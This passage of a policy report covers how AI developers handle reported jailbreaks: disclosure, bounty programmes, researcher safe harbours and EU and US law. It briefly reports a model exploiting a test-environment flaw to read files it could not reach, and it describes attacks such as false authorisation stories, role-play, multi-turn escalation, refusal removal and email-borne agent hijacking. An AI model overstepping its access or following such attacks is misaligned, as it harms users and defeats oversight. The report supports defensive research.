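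Anthropic's later statements suggest how it would answer. On June 12 it said that every potential jailbreak disclosed to it so far had produced either harmless responses or minor findings. It also considers leaked system prompts irrelevant to cybersecurity, and publishes its own. Anthropic didn't name Pliny in either statement, so they don't establish whether this jailbreak was serious.

Pliny and Anthropic could both be largely right. Getting even one forbidden exploit out of Fable 5 would show that its safeguards can fail, which Anthropic already admits, but not that an attacker could get one reliably or that other models couldn't produce the same exploit.

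Anthropic would first need to establish which model wrote the code, since Fable 5's service sends some blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It could then check that the exploit works, see whether weaker models can write it without a jailbreak, and try the same technique on other tasks. If the technique is public, it would score highly for discoverability, but the other three scores would depend on these tests because a screenshot of an alarming answer isn't enough to determine them.

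Public claims still deserve a quick response. Anthropic now has a reporting programme on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security researchers, but some people will always prefer to post their results online. A developer that waits for a formal report gives attackers time to copy a technique that may work.

### What an open-weight developer can do

The developer of an open-weight model can investigate a jailbreak as well as Anthropic can, but it can't make everyone stop using the vulnerable version.

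| Stage | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the report | Developer can provide a reporting channel | Same |
| Reproduce it | Developer tests its own service | Developer can do this, and so can anyone else who has the weights |
| Judge severity | Developer compares the result with other tools | Same, but it should also consider what attackers could do by altering the weights |
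| Limit harm | Developer can restrict or suspend the model for everyone | Developer can restrict only its own service and ask other hosts to act |
| Fix it | Developer updates the service for all users | Developer can publish a new version, but old copies remain vulnerable |
| Retest | Developer tests the updated service | Developer can test the new version |
| Inform people | Developer can contact its customers | Developer can publish a notice but can't identify everyone who has a copy |

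In Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, a cover story about an authorised exercise worked 64% of the time. Z.ai could add a filter for that story to its own service, share it with other hosts, and train the next version to resist such stories better. These steps would protect the public from people who use those services, but someone who downloaded GLM-5.3 in August could keep using the same cover story indefinitely.

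Ordinary software has a similar problem with old versions, but most of its users want the update because the flaw puts them at risk. A person who jailbreaks their own copy of a model benefits from the flaw, so they have a reason to keep the old version. The updates are mostly installed by hospitals, schools and hosting companies that were already trying to prevent misuse. Announcing a fix may also help attackers, who learn which weakness to look for in older copies.

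A severity score can also be misleading here. Anyone with a few thousand dollars to spend on abliteration can remove most of GLM-5.3's refusals, so a new jailbreak gives that person little extra. An assessor who compares the jailbreak with existing tools, including altered copies of the same model, might rate it close to zero. That rating would be fair for the jailbreak, but it wouldn't measure how dangerous the model is.

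Reported jailbreaks still matter to open-weight developers, because many people use their models through hosted services and have neither the hardware nor the skill to alter the weights. But if Amazon's researchers had found a truly dangerous jailbreak for a downloadable model, its developer could not have withdrawn the model from every user that evening.

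## What should developers disclose about known weaknesses, and to whom?

Developers should tell everyone how their models fail and how often, and give working attacks only to people who can fix or check the weaknesses. The leading closed-model developers already publish a lot about their models' weaknesses, though they run most of the tests themselves. Some open-weight developers publish very little. Neither group has a good way to handle a flaw that affects many companies at once.

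### What each audience needs

| Audience | What it needs to know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Users | What they shouldn't trust the model with | At release, and whenever the answer changes |
| Businesses that build on the model | Test results for the version and settings they will use, and the protections they must add | Before they deploy it |
| Researchers and rival developers | Enough detail to reproduce the flaw or check their own models for it | Affected developers at once, others after a fix or a deadline |
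| Governments | Flaws that could contribute to serious harm, and which models have them | Before the public |

Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 model accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Ordinary users can do little about this except avoid relying on the model to decide who has permission to do something. A company that lets the model manage its servers should check permissions in its own software. Researchers need examples of the claims that worked and their success rates. Officials need to know if such a claim gets the model to attack a power grid, but probably not if it only gets the model to write a rude email.

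Governments also need enough context to judge what they hear, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed.

### What developers publish now

Most large developers release a system card with each new model, describing its tests, safeguards and known problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long and includes several unfavorable results. The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. It was less honest under pressure, and an outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach.

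Franco's finding that Fable 5.1 was easier to jailbreak than Fable 5 is consistent with the first of those results, although Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1. Customers need to check which version each result describes, because the public version, Fable 5.1, has more safeguards.

They should also check what other safeguards were running alongside the model. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A business that uses the API writes its own system prompt, so it may get worse results unless it includes similar instructions. Anthropic publishes its prompts, so businesses can easily borrow from them.

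Anthropic also says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. "Critical" is the highest of the five levels on its draft scale, so the statement doesn't rule out a less severe but still serious jailbreak.

Anthropic has separately published a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers are meant to block. The list is useful partly because it shows what falls outside their scope, such as scams that don't involve malware. Other classifiers cover some of the excluded subjects. A bank that read only that Fable 5 had strong safeguards might wrongly assume they were designed to stop fraud.

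Z.ai published much less about the open-weight GLM-5.2. In its assessment, CAISI listed what Z.ai had reported about the model alongside its own results.

| Subject | Anthropic, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Z.ai, for GLM-5.2, according to CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Coding ability | Results published | Results published |
| Cyber ability | Results published | No benchmark results |
| Resistance to agent hijacking | Results published | No benchmark results |
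| Safeguards against misuse | Results published | No benchmark results |

CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, in science and mathematics, so the larger problem is what Z.ai left out. A company choosing a model would have learned from Z.ai that GLM-5.2 was good at programming, but not that it would develop exploits without refusing or that it resisted public hijacking attacks.

Developers can release a model's weights and still report its weaknesses. OpenAI published tampering tests for gpt-oss, and Z.ai included cyber scores in its documentation for GLM-5.3. Open-weight developers arguably have more reason to report safeguard results, because every business that hosts the model has to decide which protections to add. Those businesses need to know how the model behaves without filters, and what it can do once someone has removed its refusals.

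Open weights make a developer's claims easier to check. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 from the public download, but it needed versions of the closed American models without their system-level safeguards to measure their full abilities, and the public can't get those versions. Anthropic's card is far more informative than Z.ai's reporting, but outsiders can verify less of it.

Developers should also keep their cards up to date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 has a changelog because the company corrected it two days after publication, partly to fix charts that labelled Fable as Mythos. Developers could use a changelog like this to record new jailbreaks, fixes and changes to safeguards, so that customers can see what has changed since they read the card.

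### Cisco's proposals for reporting test results

Conley and Chang propose that developers publish single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates side by side, break the multi-turn results down by attack strategy, and document how a model's settings affect its safety.

There is a strong case for publishing both single-turn and multi-turn results, because the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 closed models in Conley and Chang's study. They suggest reviewing any model with a gap that large before a business deploys it. This rule would flag Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate of all but a much higher single-turn rate. A large gap therefore suggests that one rate alone would mislead a buyer, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model is unsafe.

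Their evidence for reporting each strategy separately is weaker. Averaged across the models, success rates ranged from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role-play. Conley and Chang cite the gap between the most and least vulnerable models, which was 80 to 89 percentage points within each strategy. But the models were already 80 points apart on multi-turn attacks overall, so the gaps would be about as large if all five strategies worked equally well on any given model.

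A better reason for disclosure is that an individual model may have a particular weakness. Conley and Chang say that even the more resistant models varied materially in how well they resisted different jailbreak strategies. A company building a storytelling app, where users will constantly ask the model to play a role, should know if role-play defeats the model's safeguards.

They also propose holding back a new version if success rises by more than three points for any of the most effective tricks or types of content. They chose three points because the margin of error for a model's overall single-turn rate was at most 2.11 points. But comparing two versions involves two margins of error. If the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is

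√(2.11² + 2.11²) ≈ 2.98 points

A three-point threshold is just large enough for an overall rate, but too small for a single trick, which Cisco tests with fewer prompts. With 100 prompts and a success rate of about 30%, the margin of error for the difference between two versions would be about 13 points. A developer that followed the rule would often hold back a model because of chance. Using the same prompts for both versions and testing each trick with more prompts would reduce the problem.

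The proposal about settings may be the most useful to businesses. A customer who turned off reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast to save time or money would have had no warning that this raised the multi-turn success rate by 44.83 points. With five on-off settings, testing every combination would take 32 tests, but a developer could test the default and then change one setting at a time, which would take only six.

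Publishing these rates helps attackers a little by showing them where to start, but they can already find out whether role-play works by trying it a few times. Customers need the rates more, because few have the resources to run thousands of attacks before choosing a model.

### Why coordinated disclosure fits AI badly

When a researcher finds a flaw in ordinary software, the usual practice is coordinated disclosure. The researcher tells the company privately, the company fixes the flaw, and both publish the details on an agreed date so that users know to install the update. If the flaw affects several companies' products, an organisation such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help them agree on a schedule.

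Jailbreak disclosure is harder to coordinate because the same jailbreak often affects models from many developers. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which whoever finds a flaw must contact each developer separately, because companies don't pass reports on by default. They found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

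Waiting until everyone is ready also takes too long. Suppose a jailbreak affects seven developers, and each has an 80% chance of fixing it within 90 days. If their chances are independent, the probability that all seven finish in time is

0.8^7 ≈ 0.21

Telling more companies also makes a leak more likely. If each of the seven had a 5% chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak would be about 30%.

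A developer may also be unable to fix a jailbreak completely. Anthropic's fix for the jailbreak behind Fable 5's suspension, for example, still occasionally lets the technique through. If researchers had to wait for a complete fix, they could never publish.

People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Ordinary software usually either has a particular bug or doesn't, but Longpre and colleagues point out that AI models have no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model soon after launch, and that Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak.

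Confirming a fix can be difficult because a closed service can change without showing users a new version number, and a jailbreak can fail by chance. A jailbreak that works on 20% of attempts has about an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten failures don't prove that the developer has fixed the weakness.

A researcher and a developer could avoid some of these problems by agreeing in advance on a set of test requests, a target success rate and a publication date. For example, the developer might aim to get a technique's success rate below 1% within 60 days, and the researcher might publish a general description after 90 days whether or not the developer had succeeded. A slow company would be under pressure to fix the weakness before publication, and both sides could use the test requests to measure how well the fix worked.

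### Sending one report to many developers

Longpre and others argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that outsiders need a dependable way to report flaws in general-purpose AI. Their definition of a flaw can include problems that involve no attacker and have not yet harmed anyone. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends standard report forms and coordination centres that send reports to whoever needs them. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency could subscribe to those about cybersecurity.

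Longpre and colleagues studied 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts for their 2026 follow-up. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, had seven fields, while the one from MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, had 53. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

The forms often left out details that developers need. "Claude" could mean any of several models, in different modes, reached through Anthropic's app, its API or another company's product. Without these details, Anthropic might test the wrong model or service and conclude there was no problem.

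Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a system for reporting flaws through a form with six required fields and up to 30 in total. Reporters state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Because even possessing evidence of a flaw involving such material can be illegal, FLARE-AI directs those reporters to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the material. Only one of the 12 existing systems offered any guidance on such cases.

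For other flaws, FLARE-AI produces a standard report that the reporter can download or send to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. It doesn't store the reports, so there is no central collection for attackers to steal. Reporters still have to choose recipients carefully, because some incident databases publish what they receive. They should send a working jailbreak only to affected developers and trusted coordinators. A general description is enough for a public database.

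Longpre and colleagues improved the form using feedback from security researchers, who had used early versions to describe flaws they had found. Nobody has yet shown that the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. It can't make a company act on the reports it receives, so developers should still commit to a deadline for replying.

### What bounty programmes leave out

Many companies run bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting flaws. But Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found that 36% of 264 AI companies had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind. Only 18% mentioned AI-specific flaws in their policies. Among companies that supply models, only 8% lacked a channel.

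Few of the policies covered jailbreaks. Of the 11 that mentioned them, three accepted reports of them. Of the ten that mentioned model extraction (stealing or copying a model), nine accepted reports of it. Companies seem more willing to hear about threats to their own property than about ways their products could harm other people.

Companies that exclude jailbreaks have practical reasons. Google's policy says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Other companies cite results that they can't reproduce or that have no clear effect on security. These reasons make sense when a chatbot swears on request, but they make much less sense when it helps build a weapon, which could hurt people other than the user.

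Piao and colleagues collected policies up to August 2025, and developers have since opened more channels.

| Programme | What it accepts | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Agent hijacking, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around account bans | Excludes jailbreaks; hijacking must work at least half the time |
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks on biological risks, with a $50,000 reward | Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement |
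| Anthropic's HackerOne programme for Fable 5 | Potential cyber jailbreaks | Doesn't cover other subjects |

OpenAI (2026) launched the first of these programmes in March. It can make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear remedy. Hijacking attacks must work at least 50% of the time to qualify, which helps staff reproduce a report, but that threshold is too high to measure danger well. An attack that works 10% of the time could still compromise 100 people if a criminal sent it to 1,000.

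OpenAI (2026) announced in July that its biology programme would become permanent, and doubled the top reward. Keeping the programme's findings secret makes sense, because a public universal jailbreak could help someone make a weapon. But depending on its terms, a non-disclosure agreement could stop a researcher from warning another company that its model has the same flaw. OpenAI could reduce this problem by warning other companies itself and by publishing how many universal jailbreaks the programme finds.

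A company can pay bounties for only some jailbreaks and still read reports about the rest. Paying for every jailbreak could produce thousands of trivial reports.

### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers may break a service's rules by testing its safeguards. In a brief, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI says companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending people who report flaws. It recommends safe harbours, which are promises not to punish researchers who test a system in good faith and follow agreed rules.

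Stanford HAI reports in its brief that none of the seven leading developers in a 2024 study offered comprehensive protection. Some gave selected researchers special access, but *Position*, the paper presenting the study, calls this an inadequate substitute because such programmes are underfunded, represent a limited part of the research community and aren't independent of the companies.

Protection for researchers has become more common, at least on paper. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of policies that mentioned AI flaws, compared with 18% of those that didn't. But a clause written for ordinary software bugs may not protect a researcher who has asked a model many questions about pathogens. In January, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. CyberScoop reports that it builds on earlier protections, including a policy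 under which the US Justice Department stopped seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research.

A company's promise covers only its own services, so a researcher who tests one jailbreak on seven companies' models needs permission from all seven. Companies also have to tell researchers apart from attackers, who may send the same prompts. Asking researchers to register before testing would help, as long as companies can't use registration to turn away their critics.

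Researchers need less protection to test a downloaded model, since no company can suspend their access to it. They still have to comply with the licence and with laws on dangerous or illegal material.

### Should researchers publish working attacks?

Publishing an attack lets other people check that it works and test their own defences against it. It also makes the problem harder for a company to ignore. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure by outsiders has made software companies fix flaws much faster. Anthropic also defends publishing software flaws, arguing that it helps defenders, who learn what to fix, more than attackers.

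That argument is less convincing for jailbreaks. Millions of users can protect themselves from a published software flaw by installing an update, but only the developer can fix a jailbreak for a closed model, and the developer could have learned about it privately. Publication can also help attackers directly. In *For Research Purpose Only*, He and Li (2026) found that jailbreak research can be used to attack leading models. They released their code while working with developers on countermeasures.

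Private reports have led to fixes. In its 2025 newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI says that its testers got past all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards and that OpenAI fixed the vulnerability before releasing the model. FAR.AI also told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that their models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas, such as that they should join extremist groups. Newer models did this much less often, with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases.

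This is FAR.AI's own account of its influence, and other changes to the models may explain some of the improvement. But it is good evidence that researchers can help by reporting a flaw without publishing the attack, since FAR.AI withheld the details of its GPT-5 tests for a disclosure period. It is less clear whether developers would respond as quickly if they knew researchers would never publish.

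The best default is to publish what kind of attack worked, which models it affected, how often it succeeded and whether the developer has fixed the weakness. The exact prompts should go to affected developers and to independent testers who can check the claim. Researchers can publish more once the fix has held up, or if the attack reveals nothing dangerous. If a developer ignores a report, researchers can publish the general findings on the agreed date without releasing a ready-made attack.

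### What changes when the weights are public

Delaying publication gives a closed developer time to fix its service, but it doesn't protect old copies of an open-weight model. A new jailbreak adds little for someone who can already remove the model's refusals, so the main dangers are misuse through hosted services and attacks that also work on closed models. Researchers can still publish attacks on open-weight models, but they should first warn the main hosting companies and, like the organisers of the agent-hijacking competition, check that the attack fails on closed models.

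Developers should be more open about agent hijacking than about jailbreaks, because the person running a hijacked model is the victim, not someone who wants the attack to succeed. A company using an old copy of an open-weight model to read its email would want to know that an instruction hidden in a message could make the model leak the company's files. The developer can't contact everyone who downloaded the model, so a public warning may be the only way to reach that company.

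The warning should list the vulnerable versions and explain what users can do, such as installing a newer version, adding a filter or requiring approval before the model sends messages. It doesn't need to include the text of a working attack. The developer should put the warning on the model's download page and ask sites that host modified copies to do the same, because many users will never read the original system card.

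## What does the law require after a model is released?

No law in force in the EU or the US on December 6, 2026 required developers to report or fix every jailbreak. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to control serious risks, which can include fixing a jailbreak, and California requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish. Most reporting duties begin only after somebody has been hurt. These rules cover both open-weight and closed models, but an open-weight developer often can't find out about the harm or stop it.

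| Rule | Status on December 6, 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or of children | In force since December 2 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products released after December 8 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary |
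| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, but takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| US federal reviews of new models | Voluntary |
| China's rules for public AI services | In force since August 2023 |

### The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, uploading weights to a public download site counts as putting a model on that market, so the Act can apply to Z.ai in Beijing as well as Anthropic in San Francisco.

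A developer's duties depend on the model's licence and on whether the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is powerful enough to cause harm on a very large scale. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) sets them out roughly like this:

| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
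| Inform businesses that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and summarise the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attack the model in tests, and assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Keep the model secure | No | No | Yes |

According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer who wants the open-source exemption must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model. Some open-weight licences may be too restrictive to qualify, including GLM-5.3's, which includes a security review for the largest companies.

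Developers without the exemption must tell other businesses about a model's limitations as well as its abilities. Exempt developers of open-weight models don't have to, even though the businesses that host these models need this information most.

Developers of models with systemic risk lose the exemption and must also notify the Commission, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations, according to the compliance guide *GPAI models*. A common estimate of training compute is

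calculations ≈ 6 × weights used for each token × tokens of training text

Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. A hypothetical model that uses 40 billion weights per token would take about 7.2 × 10^24 calculations to train on 30 trillion tokens, which is below the threshold. It could still be very good at hacking if its developer trained it on the right tasks. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but until it does, the developer may have no duty to test the model's safeguards or report incidents.

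### What counts as a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. A jailbreak that a researcher demonstrates in private causes none of these, so it doesn't trigger a report by itself.

The duty to reduce systemic risk is more useful here, because it applies before anyone is harmed. A developer that learned of a universal jailbreak for biological weapons and did nothing would have trouble arguing that it was still reducing that risk. But the Act sets no deadline for fixing a jailbreak and doesn't define how well a fix has to work.

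The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to make their safeguards robust enough against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, taking account of how they release the model. They also agree to send the first report of an incident within a set time after learning that the model was involved:

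| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

Signing is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign. The Act still applies to companies that don't sign, and they must show in another way that they comply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July law that amended the Act, states that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory complies.

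### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties applied immediately to models released from August 2, 2025 onward, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them for the first year (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The office began enforcement on August 2, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

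It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Such an order could take a closed model offline within hours but would not affect existing copies of an open-weight model.

The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medical devices, by a year or more. It left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, as the National Law Review notes. It also expanded the AI Office's powers over products that a developer builds on its own model, so the office can supervise both a chatbot and its underlying model when the same company makes both.

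### The one explicit duty to correct misuse

The Omnibus also added something close to a duty to fix jailbreaks, but only for two kinds of content: realistic sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. Since December 2, the EU has banned AI systems built to create either. The ban also covers any system that can predictably and repeatedly produce such material "without requiring significant technical modification", if the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent this and "to correct observed or reported misuse".

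If someone reports a prompt that reliably gets past an image generator's filters, the provider has to take reasonable steps to correct the problem. European Union lawmakers list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters and abuse detection. They consider safeguards adequate if these match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

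The ban also applies to open-source systems, but what counts as reasonable depends on how the provider released the system. Lawmakers cite open-source releases as an example. A provider that hosts its generator can add a filter for all users. If the generator is downloadable, the provider might satisfy the law by fixing its own service and publishing a safer version, though no court has decided this yet.

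The meaning of "significant technical modification" will also matter. A prompt doesn't modify the model, so a provider can't use this phrase to dismiss a simple jailbreak. Retraining a model on a large set of illegal images is probably a significant modification. Abliteration is harder to classify because the first person to do it may need skill and computing time, while everyone else can download the result.

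### Product liability from December 9

Regulators can punish a developer under the AI Act, and an injured person can claim compensation under product liability law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product. The EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* adds that this includes software people use through the cloud, and that lawmakers treat AI providers as manufacturers.

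The directive covers only products released after December 8, 2026. All the models discussed so far came out earlier, so the EU's 1985 liability rules still apply to them, although a substantial update could count as a new release.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, including during reasonably foreseeable use. Courts will have to decide what the public can expect of a language model. Since no developer can prevent all jailbreaks, one that the developer didn't know about seems like weak evidence of a defect, but one it has known about for six months is much stronger evidence. A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that defence fails once a researcher has reported the defect.

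Under the directive, a manufacturer usually escapes liability if the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. It loses that defence if the defect comes from a lack of updates needed for safety and the product is still under its control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, as heise online's *EU directive* explains. The directive doesn't order anyone to publish updates, but it can make a manufacturer pay for the consequences of not doing so.

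A closed developer clearly has this control, since it runs the model. An open-weight developer arguably has it too, because it can publish a new version. But lawmakers did not intend manufacturers to be liable when an owner fails to install an update. Publishing a fix should therefore give an open-weight developer some protection from liability, even though old copies remain in use.

The directive's exclusion for free and open-source software could matter more. It covers software that the developer creates or supplies outside commercial activity, so a university that publishes a model for research would probably qualify. But giving a model away doesn't make the release non-commercial, and a company such as Z.ai also sells access to the models it publishes. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial, according to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101*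 (2024). A file of weights released without training code may not count as "open-source software" at all.

Even when the directive applies, many victims of a jailbreak couldn't claim under it. If a criminal gets a model to write ransomware and uses it to lock a hospital's computers, the hospital can't claim for its losses, because only natural persons can claim and the directive excludes data and property used only for professional purposes. A patient injured as a result might have a claim. The criminal's involvement wouldn't reduce the developer's liability to the patient, and a disclaimer in the model's licence couldn't remove that liability.

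The patient would still have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its records of reported jailbreaks. Disclosure would help more against a closed developer, which may have logs of the criminal's conversation, because there may be no record of what happened on a self-hosted copy. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

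### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's frontier AI law, on September 29, 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). This matters for models such as GLM-5.3, whose recent gains came entirely from later training.

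Every covered developer must publish basic information when it releases a model, including the model's intended uses and a way to contact the company. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. With each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside testers were involved. A system card can satisfy these requirements.

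SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available for others to use, modify or copy, which fits an open-weight release. Size is more likely to exclude an open-weight developer. Z.ai's 2025 revenue, for instance, was $105 million, far below the threshold for the law's heavier duties.

Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state:

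- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape oversight, outside a test, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely

A successful jailbreak isn't on this list. It could lead to harm from a catastrophic risk, but the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

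The last condition leaves a gap. If a criminal directs a jailbroken model through a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage, the attack may not count because a human supervised it, though it would count if an agent had acted alone. The gap matters because attacks by people using AI as a tool seem to be among the most likely harms from jailbreaks.

New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definitions. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows how it differs from California's law:

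| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above 10^26 calculations | The same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Deadline for most incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one occurred |
| Deadline for imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement every two years and pay fees |
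| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York also exempts universities' AI research and lets its regulator write further rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that when the governor signed the original bill, she said developers could describe the limits of their knowledge when reporting incidents with models modified by unaffiliated third parties. This suggests that she expected some reports about modified models.

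The federal government could still weaken both laws. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 order meant to override state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so developers have to comply unless Congress or a court intervenes.

### Voluntary federal reviews

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, created a system for reviewing new models before release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build classified tests of cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.

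All of this is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out using that part to create a mandatory licence. The order also doesn't require developers to report jailbreaks found after release. It sets up a clearinghouse for flaws in ordinary software, which Anthropic has promised to take part in. Anthropic has also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share its new safeguards for testing, but these promises aren't legal duties, and other companies don't have to make them.

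As of August, the framework didn't cover open models, according to The Next Web. That omission is hard to justify, because a review before release is the last chance to act on a serious finding about an open-weight model.

### Can export controls suspend a model?

On June 2, the administration signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing. Ten days later, it used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was the first known use of such controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It didn't strictly contradict the June 2 order, which limits only what agencies can do under its own framework, not under their older powers.

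The government never published the June 12 order, so outsiders can only guess its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce often sends these letters to chip companies about specific customers in China.

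Anthropic's case stretches this power. The reported jailbreak involved software flaws, and it isn't clear how those relate to weapons of mass destruction. The order also covered every foreign national instead of a few suspicious customers, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented.

Using a hosted model may not be an export at all. A customer in Paris receives text from Fable 5 but never its weights, and in a 2009 advisory opinion, the Commerce Department concluded that selling remote computing power was not in itself an export of software or technology. The department could argue that a model able to write expert exploits is different because its answers may contain technology worth controlling. But that argument would only support restricting those answers, and most requests to Fable 5 have nothing to do with exploits.

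A company would have trouble getting quick answers from a court. The 2018 law exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual rules for challenging a federal agency, although a company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional. Anthropic complied, and the government lifted the controls 18 days later, so the episode settled none of these questions.

The same power would be much weaker against an open-weight model. Export rules generally don't apply to software that anyone can freely obtain, and an order to the developer wouldn't disable copies that people had already downloaded. Commerce might be able to stop an American company before it published the weights, though that would raise free-speech questions. It has no comparable way to stop a Chinese company. In an emergency, export controls are therefore most effective against the models that are already easiest to fix.

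### China's rules

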